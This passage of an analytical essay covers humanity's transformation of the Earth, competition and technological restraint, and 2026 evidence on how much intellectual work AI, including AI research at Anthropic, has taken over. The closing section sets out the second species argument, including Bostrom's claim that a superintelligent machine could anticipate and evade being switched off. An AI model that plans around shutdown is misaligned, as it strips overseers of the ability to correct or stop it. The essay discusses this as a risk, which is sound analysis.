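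This let farmers grow more food without ploughing as much new land. Ellis and colleagues find that intensive land use spread faster in the late nineteenth century and levelled off by the middle of the twentieth, which they attribute to farmers producing more on the land they already used. Fertiliser also helps explain how the total mass of land mammals quadrupled after 1850 while wild mammals declined. Fossil fuels, fertiliser and more productive crops let the land support far more people and livestock than it otherwise could have.

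Some of the fertiliser that crops do not take up washes into rivers and coastal waters, where it feeds algal blooms that can use up the oxygen and kill fish. Some soil microbes turn nitrogen into nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas. Meanwhile, as *Transformation of the nitrogen cycle* (2008) points out, farmers in some parts of the world still have too little nitrogen to grow enough food.

### Nuclear weapons and the Anthropocene vote

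Nuclear weapons have changed the landscape far less than the plough, though they could change it faster. A farming society needs generations to clear a forest, while the crews of a few submarines could destroy dozens of cities in an afternoon. So far, the most widespread physical effect of nuclear weapons is a faint layer of fallout from atmospheric tests, which spread plutonium, an element extremely rare in nature, all over the world.

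Geologists divide Earth's history using changes that they can find in rock and sediment around the world. A working group set up in 2009 proposed that the present epoch, the Holocene, which began 11,700 years ago, had ended around 1950 and been followed by a new one, the Anthropocene. The group chose the bed of Crawford Lake in Ontario as its reference point. ABC17 News' *Proposal to mark a new chapter in Earth's history rejected, scientists say* reports that the sediment there preserves plutonium from bomb tests.

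In March 2024, the responsible committee of geologists rejected the proposal by 12 votes to 4, with 3 abstentions, according to *The Anthropocene* by the International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS). Critics argued that people had changed the planet long before 1950, that an epoch shorter than a human lifetime did not fit a scale whose units last thousands or millions of years, and that human effects began at different times in different places. Some geologists prefer to call the Anthropocene an "event", like the rise of oxygen in the atmosphere more than two billion years ago, because an event needs no single starting date.

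The vote settled only whether the Anthropocene is a formal unit of geological time, not whether people have transformed the planet. One of the main objections was that this transformation had started much earlier. In their joint statement, IUGS and the International Commission on Stratigraphy (ICS), which maintains the geological time scale, call the term "an invaluable descriptor of human impact on the Earth system". Eco News' *Global evidence reveals the scale of humanity's imprint in Earth's geology* (2026) reports on an international review that again argues for a new epoch.

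### What machines took over, and what they left to people

Many of these technologies did work that people had done with their own bodies or with animals. Others, such as writing and calculating machines, helped with mental work. They changed the land less directly, but a state could hardly tax distant farms without written records.

| Technology | What it replaced or extended | What it left to people |
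|---|---|---|
| Cooking fire | Digestion, by breaking down food before anyone ate it | Finding food and deciding what was safe to eat |
| Livestock | Digestion, by turning grass into food, and muscle, by pulling ploughs and carts | Breeding, herding and deciding where to plough |
| Steam engine and tractor | Human muscle and animal power | Steering, repairs and deciding what to do with the power |
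| Writing and printing | Memory | Deciding what to record and whether to believe it |
| Calculating machine | Calculation | Choosing the problem, setting up the sum and using the answer |

Fertiliser and nuclear weapons are missing from the table because they did not take over a human function in the same way. Fertiliser factories do the work of bacteria, and no human ability corresponds to splitting atoms.

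Each entry in the right-hand column includes a choice. Machines sometimes left people with more choices to make than before. A horse chooses its own footing and may find its own way home, while a basic tractor goes wherever the driver steers it. A farmer who replaced horses with a tractor gained a great deal of pulling power but still had to decide where every furrow went.

Earlier machines carried out people's choices, whereas an AI system can also decide which field to plough, what to plant there and whether the plan is working. AI's current ability to do this varies by task, but no improvement to a steam engine would have let it choose a crop. If machines take over these decisions as well as the physical work, people can no longer count on having a part in changing the Earth merely because machines need someone to direct them.

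People had already handed over some choices, which makes the contrast less sharp. A thermostat controls when the heating turns on. A market helps determine how much wheat the world grows, though nobody chooses the total. Banks have long used software to approve or refuse loans, and an applicant it rejects may never speak to anyone.

These cases differ in how much people decide beforehand. The thermostat follows a simple rule written by its designer, and someone in the house sets the temperature. The loan software may apply thousands of rules, but if programmers wrote them, someone can in principle find the one that led to a refusal. A market has no designer who sets its goals, but its prices still come largely from people deciding what to buy and sell. An AI system that learns from examples can make choices that nobody wrote a rule for, including in situations its designers never considered.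 If a building's owner tells such a system to keep the tenants comfortable at a reasonable cost, the system may have to decide how warm "comfortable" is, a decision that people make themselves when they set a thermostat.

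## Did anyone steer those earlier changes?

Ben Garfinkel, who has directed the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that in a fairly strong sense "humanity has never controlled its own future". He raises this against the common worry that AI will make humanity lose that control. Over the past ten thousand years, most people went from foraging to farming, came under the rule of states, and lived with slavery, new diseases and stricter social ranks. Farmers chose which fields to plough, but nobody decided on these larger changes, and hardly anyone understood them while they were happening. Garfinkel thinks no generation gets to choose the future while societies compete hard or drift at random, though he grants that a few groups, such as the early Christians, have had a lasting effect.

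People influenced these changes, since every field someone sowed made a difference. But nobody controlled them, because nobody set the goal or could have stopped the process. If Garfinkel is right, humanity has never controlled its long-run direction, so AI cannot take that control away.

### The spread of farming

People in about a dozen regions independently domesticated plants and animals after the last ice age, according to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*. Each step could still have been somebody's choice. A family might sow wild grain near its camp, stay to guard the crop, and raise more children because it no longer had to carry them far. But farming feeds more people per hectare than foraging, so populations grew and game became scarce. The family's descendants could not all have gone back to foraging.

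Early farmers' skeletons suggest that farming often did not make people healthier. If it had, the lack of a plan would matter less, because people would have got something they might well have chosen. Adult height depends partly on food and illness in childhood, and researchers in the 1980s found that early farmers were generally shorter than foragers and had more bone disease. The review *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that later studies largely confirmed this, and attributes the decline to famine, a narrower diet and the infections that spread in permanent settlements. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a survey that found falling height in 14 analyses, covering Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Asia and the Americas.

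The size of the drop in height varied. Archaeology's *Europe's First Farmers May Have Been Shorter Than Expected* (2022) reports that early farmers in parts of Europe were about 1.5 inches (4 centimetres) shorter than the foragers before them. The researchers used ancient DNA from 167 people to allow for any differences in ancestry between farmers and local foragers, which could also explain a difference in height. *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians* estimates that men in South Asia became about 9 centimetres shorter. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016), a study of 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe, found that recovery took about 6,000 years.

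Other researchers think this picture is too uniform. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* describes a "mosaic" in which foragers and farmers in many regions differed little in body size, diet or disease. In some places, including some that took up wet rice, height held steady or rose. Weaker bones are also ambiguous evidence. *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* points out that bone that is still strong enough for its load need not break more often. Illness also takes time to mark a skeleton, so a person with marked bones may have survived something that killed others quickly.

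There is strong evidence that people in many early farming populations grew less well, but not that farming made people worse off everywhere. Some families may have accepted poorer health in return for stored food or more children. Still, it is hard to argue that farming spread because people could see that farmers lived better.

### Competition and the open door

Technological determinism is the view that technology drives social change more than people's wishes do. Historians who reject it often say that a new technology only opens a door, and people decide whether to go through. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, answered in 2015, and again ten years later on the podcast 80,000 Hours, that military and economic competition "forces us through".

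A new technique can spread even if most societies ignore it at first. One group adopts it and gains wealth, soldiers or land, and its neighbours must then adopt it too or lose resources to that group. After enough rounds, nearly every surviving society uses the technique, including those whose members disliked it. This happens only when adopters gain enough to hurt those who abstain and the groups cannot hold each other to an agreement. People have more choice when either condition fails.

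The political theorist Langdon Winner described another way to lose the choice in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). In what he called "reverse adaptation", people build a system to serve some purpose, come to depend on it, and then change their purposes to suit what it can do. Americans, for example, built their cities around the car without pressure from any foreign rival. Because homes were then far from shops and jobs, it became hard to create a dense centre where people could walk.

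Dafoe groups Winner with Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul, who also wrote about technology as a force with its own direction. Later scholars, the social constructivists, objected that anyone who studies a particular invention finds only people with interests and ideas. Early bicycles came in many designs, and nothing guaranteed the present one would win. Dafoe thinks these scholars were answering a different question, and that their close studies cannot explain very long trends, such as why archaeologists who dig deeper usually find simpler societies. Both sides can be right, because a designer may have a lot of choice about the shape of a bicycle but very little about whether the world industrialises.

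### Three thousand years of simulated war

Almost any history can be explained by competition after the fact. In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) built a simulation whose results could fail to match history. They divided Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 kilometres across and made each farming square an independent state in 1500 BCE. Each square could have "ultrasocial" traits, meaning norms and institutions that let huge numbers of strangers cooperate, such as a professional bureaucracy. These traits take resources to maintain, so a square was much more likely to lose one than to gain one.

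States then attacked their neighbours at random. Larger states and those with more ultrasocial traits were more likely to win, and a conquered square sometimes took on the winner's traits. Chariots, cavalry and other military techniques spread outwards from the edge of the Eurasian steppe, the home of horse-riding nomads. These techniques made victory more decisive and the spread of traits more likely, while mountains favoured the defenders.

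Turchin and colleagues ran the simulation up to 1500 CE and counted how often each square belonged to a state of more than about 100,000 square kilometres. They compared these counts with historical atlases for 2,647 squares in three eras. The simulation accounted for 65% of the variation in how often squares belonged to large states. When they removed the effect of the spread of military technology, that fell to 16%.

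The team had tuned the simulation's settings to the same historical record, so some of the fit is unsurprising. Madge, Colavizza and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World*, rebuilt it and got similar results. They then made states more likely to attack weak neighbours, as a sensible ruler might, and the fit became much worse:

| Share of variation explained | Original | Rebuilt version | Rebuilt, with states favouring weak targets |
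|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–500 BCE | 56% | 66% | 22% |
| 500 BCE–500 CE | 65% | 66% | 39% |
| 500–1500 CE | 48% | 49% | 26% |

With the new rule, large states quickly spread over all the available land, wherever the military techniques had started. The original result therefore depends on the assumption that rulers chose their enemies at random, which few historians would accept. The simulation also produced no recognisable empires. In the area that Rome ruled, it usually produced many tiny states, because every state had at least a 5% chance of breaking up in each two-year step. It is better at showing where large states tended to form over a thousand years than what any one state looked like.

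Later work supports the broad claim. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022) tested 17 possible causes against a global historical database and found the best support for more productive farming combined with new military technology. But in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, Bennett (2022) could match the historical record only by adding particular advances in particular regions, so when and where inventions appeared also mattered.

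These studies are good evidence that war and farming shaped the growth of states, but weaker evidence that people had no choice. Turchin and colleagues' simulation does not model what people want, so it cannot show what would have happened if rulers or their subjects had tried to resist.

### Cases of restraint

People have sometimes refused or limited a technology. The clearest success is the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later. Every country eventually joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers.

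A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, DuPont alone made about a quarter, and these companies could develop and sell substitutes instead. The public could see the ozone hole on satellite maps and understood the risk of skin cancer. Scientists could check for cheating by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported unexpected CFC emissions, then traced much of them to eastern China, and the emissions fell.

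AI partly shares the first of these features, because few companies can train the most capable systems and even fewer make the chips those systems need. It mostly lacks the others. A refrigerator maker can replace one gas with another and sell much the same refrigerator, but a company that gives up a system able to do whole jobs has to keep paying people to do them. A slow loss of human influence would not appear on a satellite map, and copying a trained AI system does not release a gas that others can detect.

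Efforts to restrain nuclear weapons have only partly succeeded. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them now, and the number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. South Africa built six weapons and dismantled them. Restraint is easier because making the material for a bomb takes large plants that inspectors and satellites can often find, and because everyone understands what the weapons do. Even so, no major power has given them up, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

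Large data centres are also hard to hide, which would help anyone trying to enforce a limit on AI. But inspectors would still have to work out what the computers are doing, since the same machines can run an online shop or train a dangerous system. The incentives also differ, because governments keep nuclear weapons mainly to deter attacks, while companies and armies gain from AI by using it every day.

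The history of biological weapons is less reassuring than it first appears. The United States renounced them in 1969, and a treaty banned them in 1972. The weapons were slow and unpredictable and could infect the attacker's own troops. The leading powers already had nuclear weapons, so they seemed to lose little by giving biological ones up. But the treaty provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Restraint held best among governments that did not much want the weapons, whereas governments and companies want AI very much.

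In 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries have since banned the cloning of babies, and nobody has shown that a cloned human exists. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so the danger to a child was obvious. Few people wanted a clone, and infertile couples had other treatments. Anyone seeking an advantage from cloned geniuses would have to wait about twenty years for them to grow up, whereas a company can benefit from an AI system within weeks.

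### Mechanize and its critic

The company Mechanize launched in April 2025 with the goal of automating all work (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*). Six months later, its founders defended that goal in an essay, using history to argue that people cannot choose whether to automate all work (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025, *The future of AI is already written*). They compare humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley" and say that any barriers people put in the stream only delay its arrival.

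Barnett and colleagues conclude that most problems have few efficient solutions, and that societies will find them. Their evidence is that different people often invent the same thing. Charles Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. The Spanish who reached Mexico in 1519 found irrigation, street grids, taxes and a standing army, though the Aztecs had developed separately for over 10,000 years.

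They dismiss the usual examples of restraint. People could limit nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job at a similar cost, but many countries built nuclear weapons because those had no comparable substitute. They call cloning only an apparent counterexample, because its benefits come too slowly to test whether people could refuse a technology with large, immediate ones. AI that replaces workers would bring such benefits, so a country that refused it would fall far behind. They also expect it to bring abundance and medical cures, and think people should be glad.

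Luke Drago, whose company builds AI meant to serve individual people, replied to Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute. He compares Mechanize's view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before birth who will be saved. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, even though people could have pushed carts, that the Romans made concrete nobody could reproduce for nearly two thousand years, and that many societies never formed states.

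The Aztecs' lack of carts is good evidence against the claim that societies always adopt the efficient solution. It is weaker evidence against Dafoe's argument, which depends on competition, because the Aztecs had no rivals with carts before 1519. Societies isolated from each other can go without a useful technology for a very long time, but few are isolated now.

Drago's other main example is renewable energy. Governments and investors funded solar and wind power long before either could compete with coal, which made both cheap enough to compete. He wants similar early funding for AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. This fits the history of CFCs, which became much easier to give up once there was a substitute. But Drago admits he cannot guarantee this will work, and that people may not stay competitive at every task forever. He also thinks the opportunity may not last, because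 the market for tools that help workers depends on workers having money to spend.

He also objects that nobody could prove Mechanize wrong, since it can say of any technology people gave up that its advantage was too small or that they will build it later. This is a fair criticism of the essay's broadest claims. History could refute the narrower claim that people do not forgo technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages, but none of the four cases of restraint clearly does. Barnett and colleagues do concede, however, that people may be able to delay or regulate such technologies, which leaves much to decide, including who owns the machines and what safeguards exist when they arrive.

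### Competition that needed people

Garfinkel offers three more precise versions of the worry about AI rather than dismissing it. Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives or the world around them, people might be unusually unhappy with the world they live in, or humanity might miss a rare chance to take control of its future by coordinating. He illustrates the first with the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in a simulated world. Those people may have no less control over the distant future than hunter-gatherers had, but they have far less over their own lives.

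All three could happen even if AI systems did what their users wanted. Garfinkel compares the third to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which failed because of politics, not the bomb's design. One reply to his post suggests that the chance to take control may also be the last, because AI will control the future one way or another.

Past changes that nobody steered give some support to the view that people can do without overall control, but the societies that competed then were made up of people and needed them. In Turchin and colleagues' simulation, a state's strength comes from its size and from the institutions that let its people cooperate. Real states needed peasants to grow food and soldiers to fight, and industrial companies needed workers and customers. A society became weaker if it adopted something that killed or drove away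 too many of its people. This gave people very little protection. It didn't rule out slavery, and farming could spread even if farmers were shorter and sicker, as long as there were more of them.

Automation could remove even that limit. If machines did the farming, fighting and manufacturing, a society could become stronger while needing fewer of its members, and competition would no longer favour societies that kept their people alive and willing to cooperate. No society has yet competed under those conditions. The nearest precedents, which Drago also cites, are states that live on oil revenue and need little from most of their citizens.

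## How much human thinking work have machines taken over?

Societies have so far needed their people in order to compete, so people's position now depends partly on how much of their work machines have taken over. This can be measured by what machines are able to do, how much they are used, or how much they are allowed to decide. A hospital might own a program that diagnoses better than its doctors, but use it for only one patient in fifty and never let it prescribe a drug. In late 2026, AI can do much more than most workplaces use it for, and people still make most of the decisions about what it works on.

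### Mathematics, forecasting and diagnosis

Mathematics has changed the most. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a blogger writing as djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. The 2026 results include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spaced, which Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved in November with unreleased versions of the company's AI model, Claude.

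Counterexamples can turn up through patient searching, but they made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

In October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems in one day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. A computer checked 42% of the results line by line. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and another 14 had needed repairs. Leech and colleagues consider this normal at the frontier of mathematics. An average result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Almost all the results came from a single AI agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field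 Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, which made no reportable progress on roughly nine in ten.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. But in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he expects that mathematicians who came to understand the new ideas would find many uses for them, some practical. A proof that nobody understands adds much less to what people can do.

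Forecasting has practical consequences because governments and companies act on forecasts. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie in a separate comparison, with ten professional forecasters beating the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The professionals had led by 20 points in spring 2025.

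In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI (2026) tested a system called MAI-DxO against general physicians on simulated cases in which both had to ask questions and order tests before naming the disease. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who could consult reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The first gap may overstate the system's advantage, since a general physician would normally send such a patient to a specialist. The second is better evidence because emergency cases are ordinary work. But a simulated case supplies any finding on request, while in a clinic someone has to feel the abdomen and notice that the patient is leaving something out.

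### Where machines still lag

All these tasks have answers that someone can eventually check. Developers improve AI systems largely through reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a computer can grade the attempts, as in coding and mathematics, but less well when success is hard to define or takes years to show.

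METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has tried to measure the difference. Its best-known chart rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a human tester needs. METR's original study, in 2025, found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the more recent pace is closer to every four. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a November update that added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Two tasks are too few to establish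 a general weakness in judgement, but designing a good test requires a sense of what is worth finding out, which is close to what people do when they set goals.

Progress also varies among tasks that computers can grade. In its note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR looked for changes in the pace of public discovery up to August. Discoveries of software flaws rose sharply. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the internet, disclosed six in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, and AI systems demonstrably found at least 18 of those. But the number of flaws that attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly. Seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish, showed no clear acceleration.

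The note offers several possible reasons: people may have spent far more money on using AI to look for flaws, some problems may suit AI better, and AI companies may be keeping their own improvements secret. Its findings also aged quickly. One of the seven measures was how fast the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size. In August, AI had made no visible difference to this measure, and the best known exponent was about 2.37, barely changed since 1990. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (Maier, 2026), an OpenAI model had proved by late November that the true value is exactly 9/4.

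None of these results required a machine to handle physical objects. Better reasoning saves less time when ideas have to be tested in the physical world. In September, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a late-stage trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. The company reports in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) that the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. People have to recruit the patients, give them the drug, examine them and wait to see how their lungs respond.

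### Machines that help to make machines

AI research matters more to the argument than any other kind of thinking work, because machines that do it help build the next machines. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion begins this way. AI research is also mostly done at a computer, and much of it has answers that can be checked.

Anthropic reports in *When AI Builds Itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude writes much of that code, while the engineer directs and reviews the work. The company adds that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

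Anthropic also estimates that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. How much human thinking this replaces depends on what counts as leading, because a system that plans a whole project has taken over far more than one that chooses the next experiment in a project someone else planned. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's data by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work already handed over, but people usually hand over the easiest parts first.

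Google DeepMind described a slower change in October. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile unless a lot changed in a few weeks or the company used different measures.

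Besides writing code, research requires deciding which experiments to run, a skill researchers often call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each participant designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so programming skill made no difference. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. AI's efficiency by this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

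This seems to conflict with METR's finding that models could not design a useful test. The most likely explanation is that Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the research question. An AI model can be very good at choosing the next step towards a fixed goal but poor at deciding which goals are worth pursuing.

Weaker evidence comes from Anthropic's own research sessions. The company selected 129 moments where people had taken a detour and asked its models for the next step. According to The Decoder, its Mythos Preview model proposed a better step than the person had taken in 64% of cases, and a model from six months earlier did so in 51%. Because the company chose only moments when people had gone wrong, the result doesn't measure how often the model would have done worse where people had chosen well.

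### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Company figures are hard to judge from outside. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of the company's staff gave little evidence about whether AI could automate research, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

Later in the year, METR took a much closer look at how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

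The main published measure is an index that combines many test scores on a single scale, which makes it possible to compare models released years apart. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose on this index before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
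| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, on well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old speed, making almost two years' worth of earlier progress in one. The figure for all developers may be lower because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate their later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do. The result also depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise steady progress.

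Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the reason for the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence of AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. In informal polls on the company's chat system, some staff put AI's speed-up as high as twelvefold. METR gave these answers little weight because staff had not thought about them for long.

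Those answers may be less wild than they look. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, set out the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add:

growth in capability = growth in efficiency + growth in compute

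If the rate of capability growth doubles while the rate of compute growth stays the same, efficiency must supply all the extra growth, so its own rate has to more than double. Efficiency must grow 2.5 times as fast as before if compute had been contributing half as much growth as efficiency, and 3 times as fast if the two had been contributing equally. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast without more computing power for experiments therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that it takes roughly 10 times as much labour, equivalent to each researcher at Anthropic doing ten days of work per day.

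The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. If progress had sped up by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, or if experiments mattered less than labour, the answer would be much smaller. Squaring also magnifies any error in the previous step.

METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life". It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The index may be misleading because it covers well-specified tasks and Anthropic's models already score near the maximum on many of its tests.

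Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. Mowshowitz infers that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable, and did so before METR had reached any conclusion.

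The public learned less than insiders did about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a considerable speedup but put it at less than double. In the confidential version, it gave a central estimate just below double and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress, if AI plausibly caused it, as a warning threshold. Cotra thinks the company has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

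### How many people use it

Most workplaces use AI much less than Anthropic does. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. The share of employees can be higher than the share of businesses because a large firm employs many people but counts as one business, and some employees use AI even though their employer hasn't adopted it.

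Neither survey measures how much work AI has taken over from people. Both count an accountant as a user whether she asks a chatbot to polish an email or lets it prepare the accounts. Companies' results suggest that deep changes are still uncommon. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. AI may help less than its test scores suggest, or firms may not yet have reorganised their work around it.

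### What people still do

People still choose most of the problems. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argues that choosing good ones is harder than it sounds. Anyone can produce endless open problems, for instance by asking for a very distant digit of pi, but he observes that the vast majority would teach nobody anything. He worries that AI is using up the good problems faster than people can replace them, and compares the shortage to a lack of drinking water in a country surrounded by sea.

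Choosing a problem no longer takes much expertise. In an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical decisions to the model. METR's note on discovery cautions that a plain prompt like this can hide the expertise of those who chose the problem, trained the model or checked the answer. Machines have also begun to help choose problems. Leech and colleagues measure OpenAI's results partly against an AI-generated list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

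Humans still set priorities, but few people take part. Managers at a handful of companies decide how much computing power goes to mathematics, products, safety or the next model. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics objected to OpenAI's October release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson reports that many people mocked the sentence online and notes that the group speaks only for its members. Requiring such a request would be a bad rule for research, since nobody asks for most discoveries in advance. But the group is right about who decided, because OpenAI chose to give 4,000 of the field's problems to a machine, and most of the people who had spent their careers on them heard about it afterwards.

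People also approve the work. Anthropic's engineers review code that they no longer type. An engineer who merges eight times as much code as in 2024 in the same hours has an eighth as much time for each line, but no longer has to write it. Approval can therefore formally remain a human task while people give each line less attention.

A person or organisation also has to answer for the result, because a program can't be held liable. OpenAI had to withdraw the three faulty proofs that a model had written, and a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from a program can lose a lawsuit or their licence.

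## Would more capable machines take control as humans did from other animals?

According to the second species argument, machines much more intelligent than humans could leave humans in the position other animals are in now. The argument is a reason to doubt that people will keep making the choices they still make about AI's work.

### Gorillas and the off switch

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people decide about forests, hunting and national parks. Russell asks whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines substantially more intelligent than they are.

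The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that people could rely on switching off a dangerous machine. In a 2015 talk quoted by AI Impacts, he compared a machine's off switch to humans' vulnerability to being choked. Chimpanzees and Neanderthals had good reasons to stop humans but never managed to, because humans "can anticipate threats and plan around them". Bostrom expects a superintelligent machine to be much better at this than people are.

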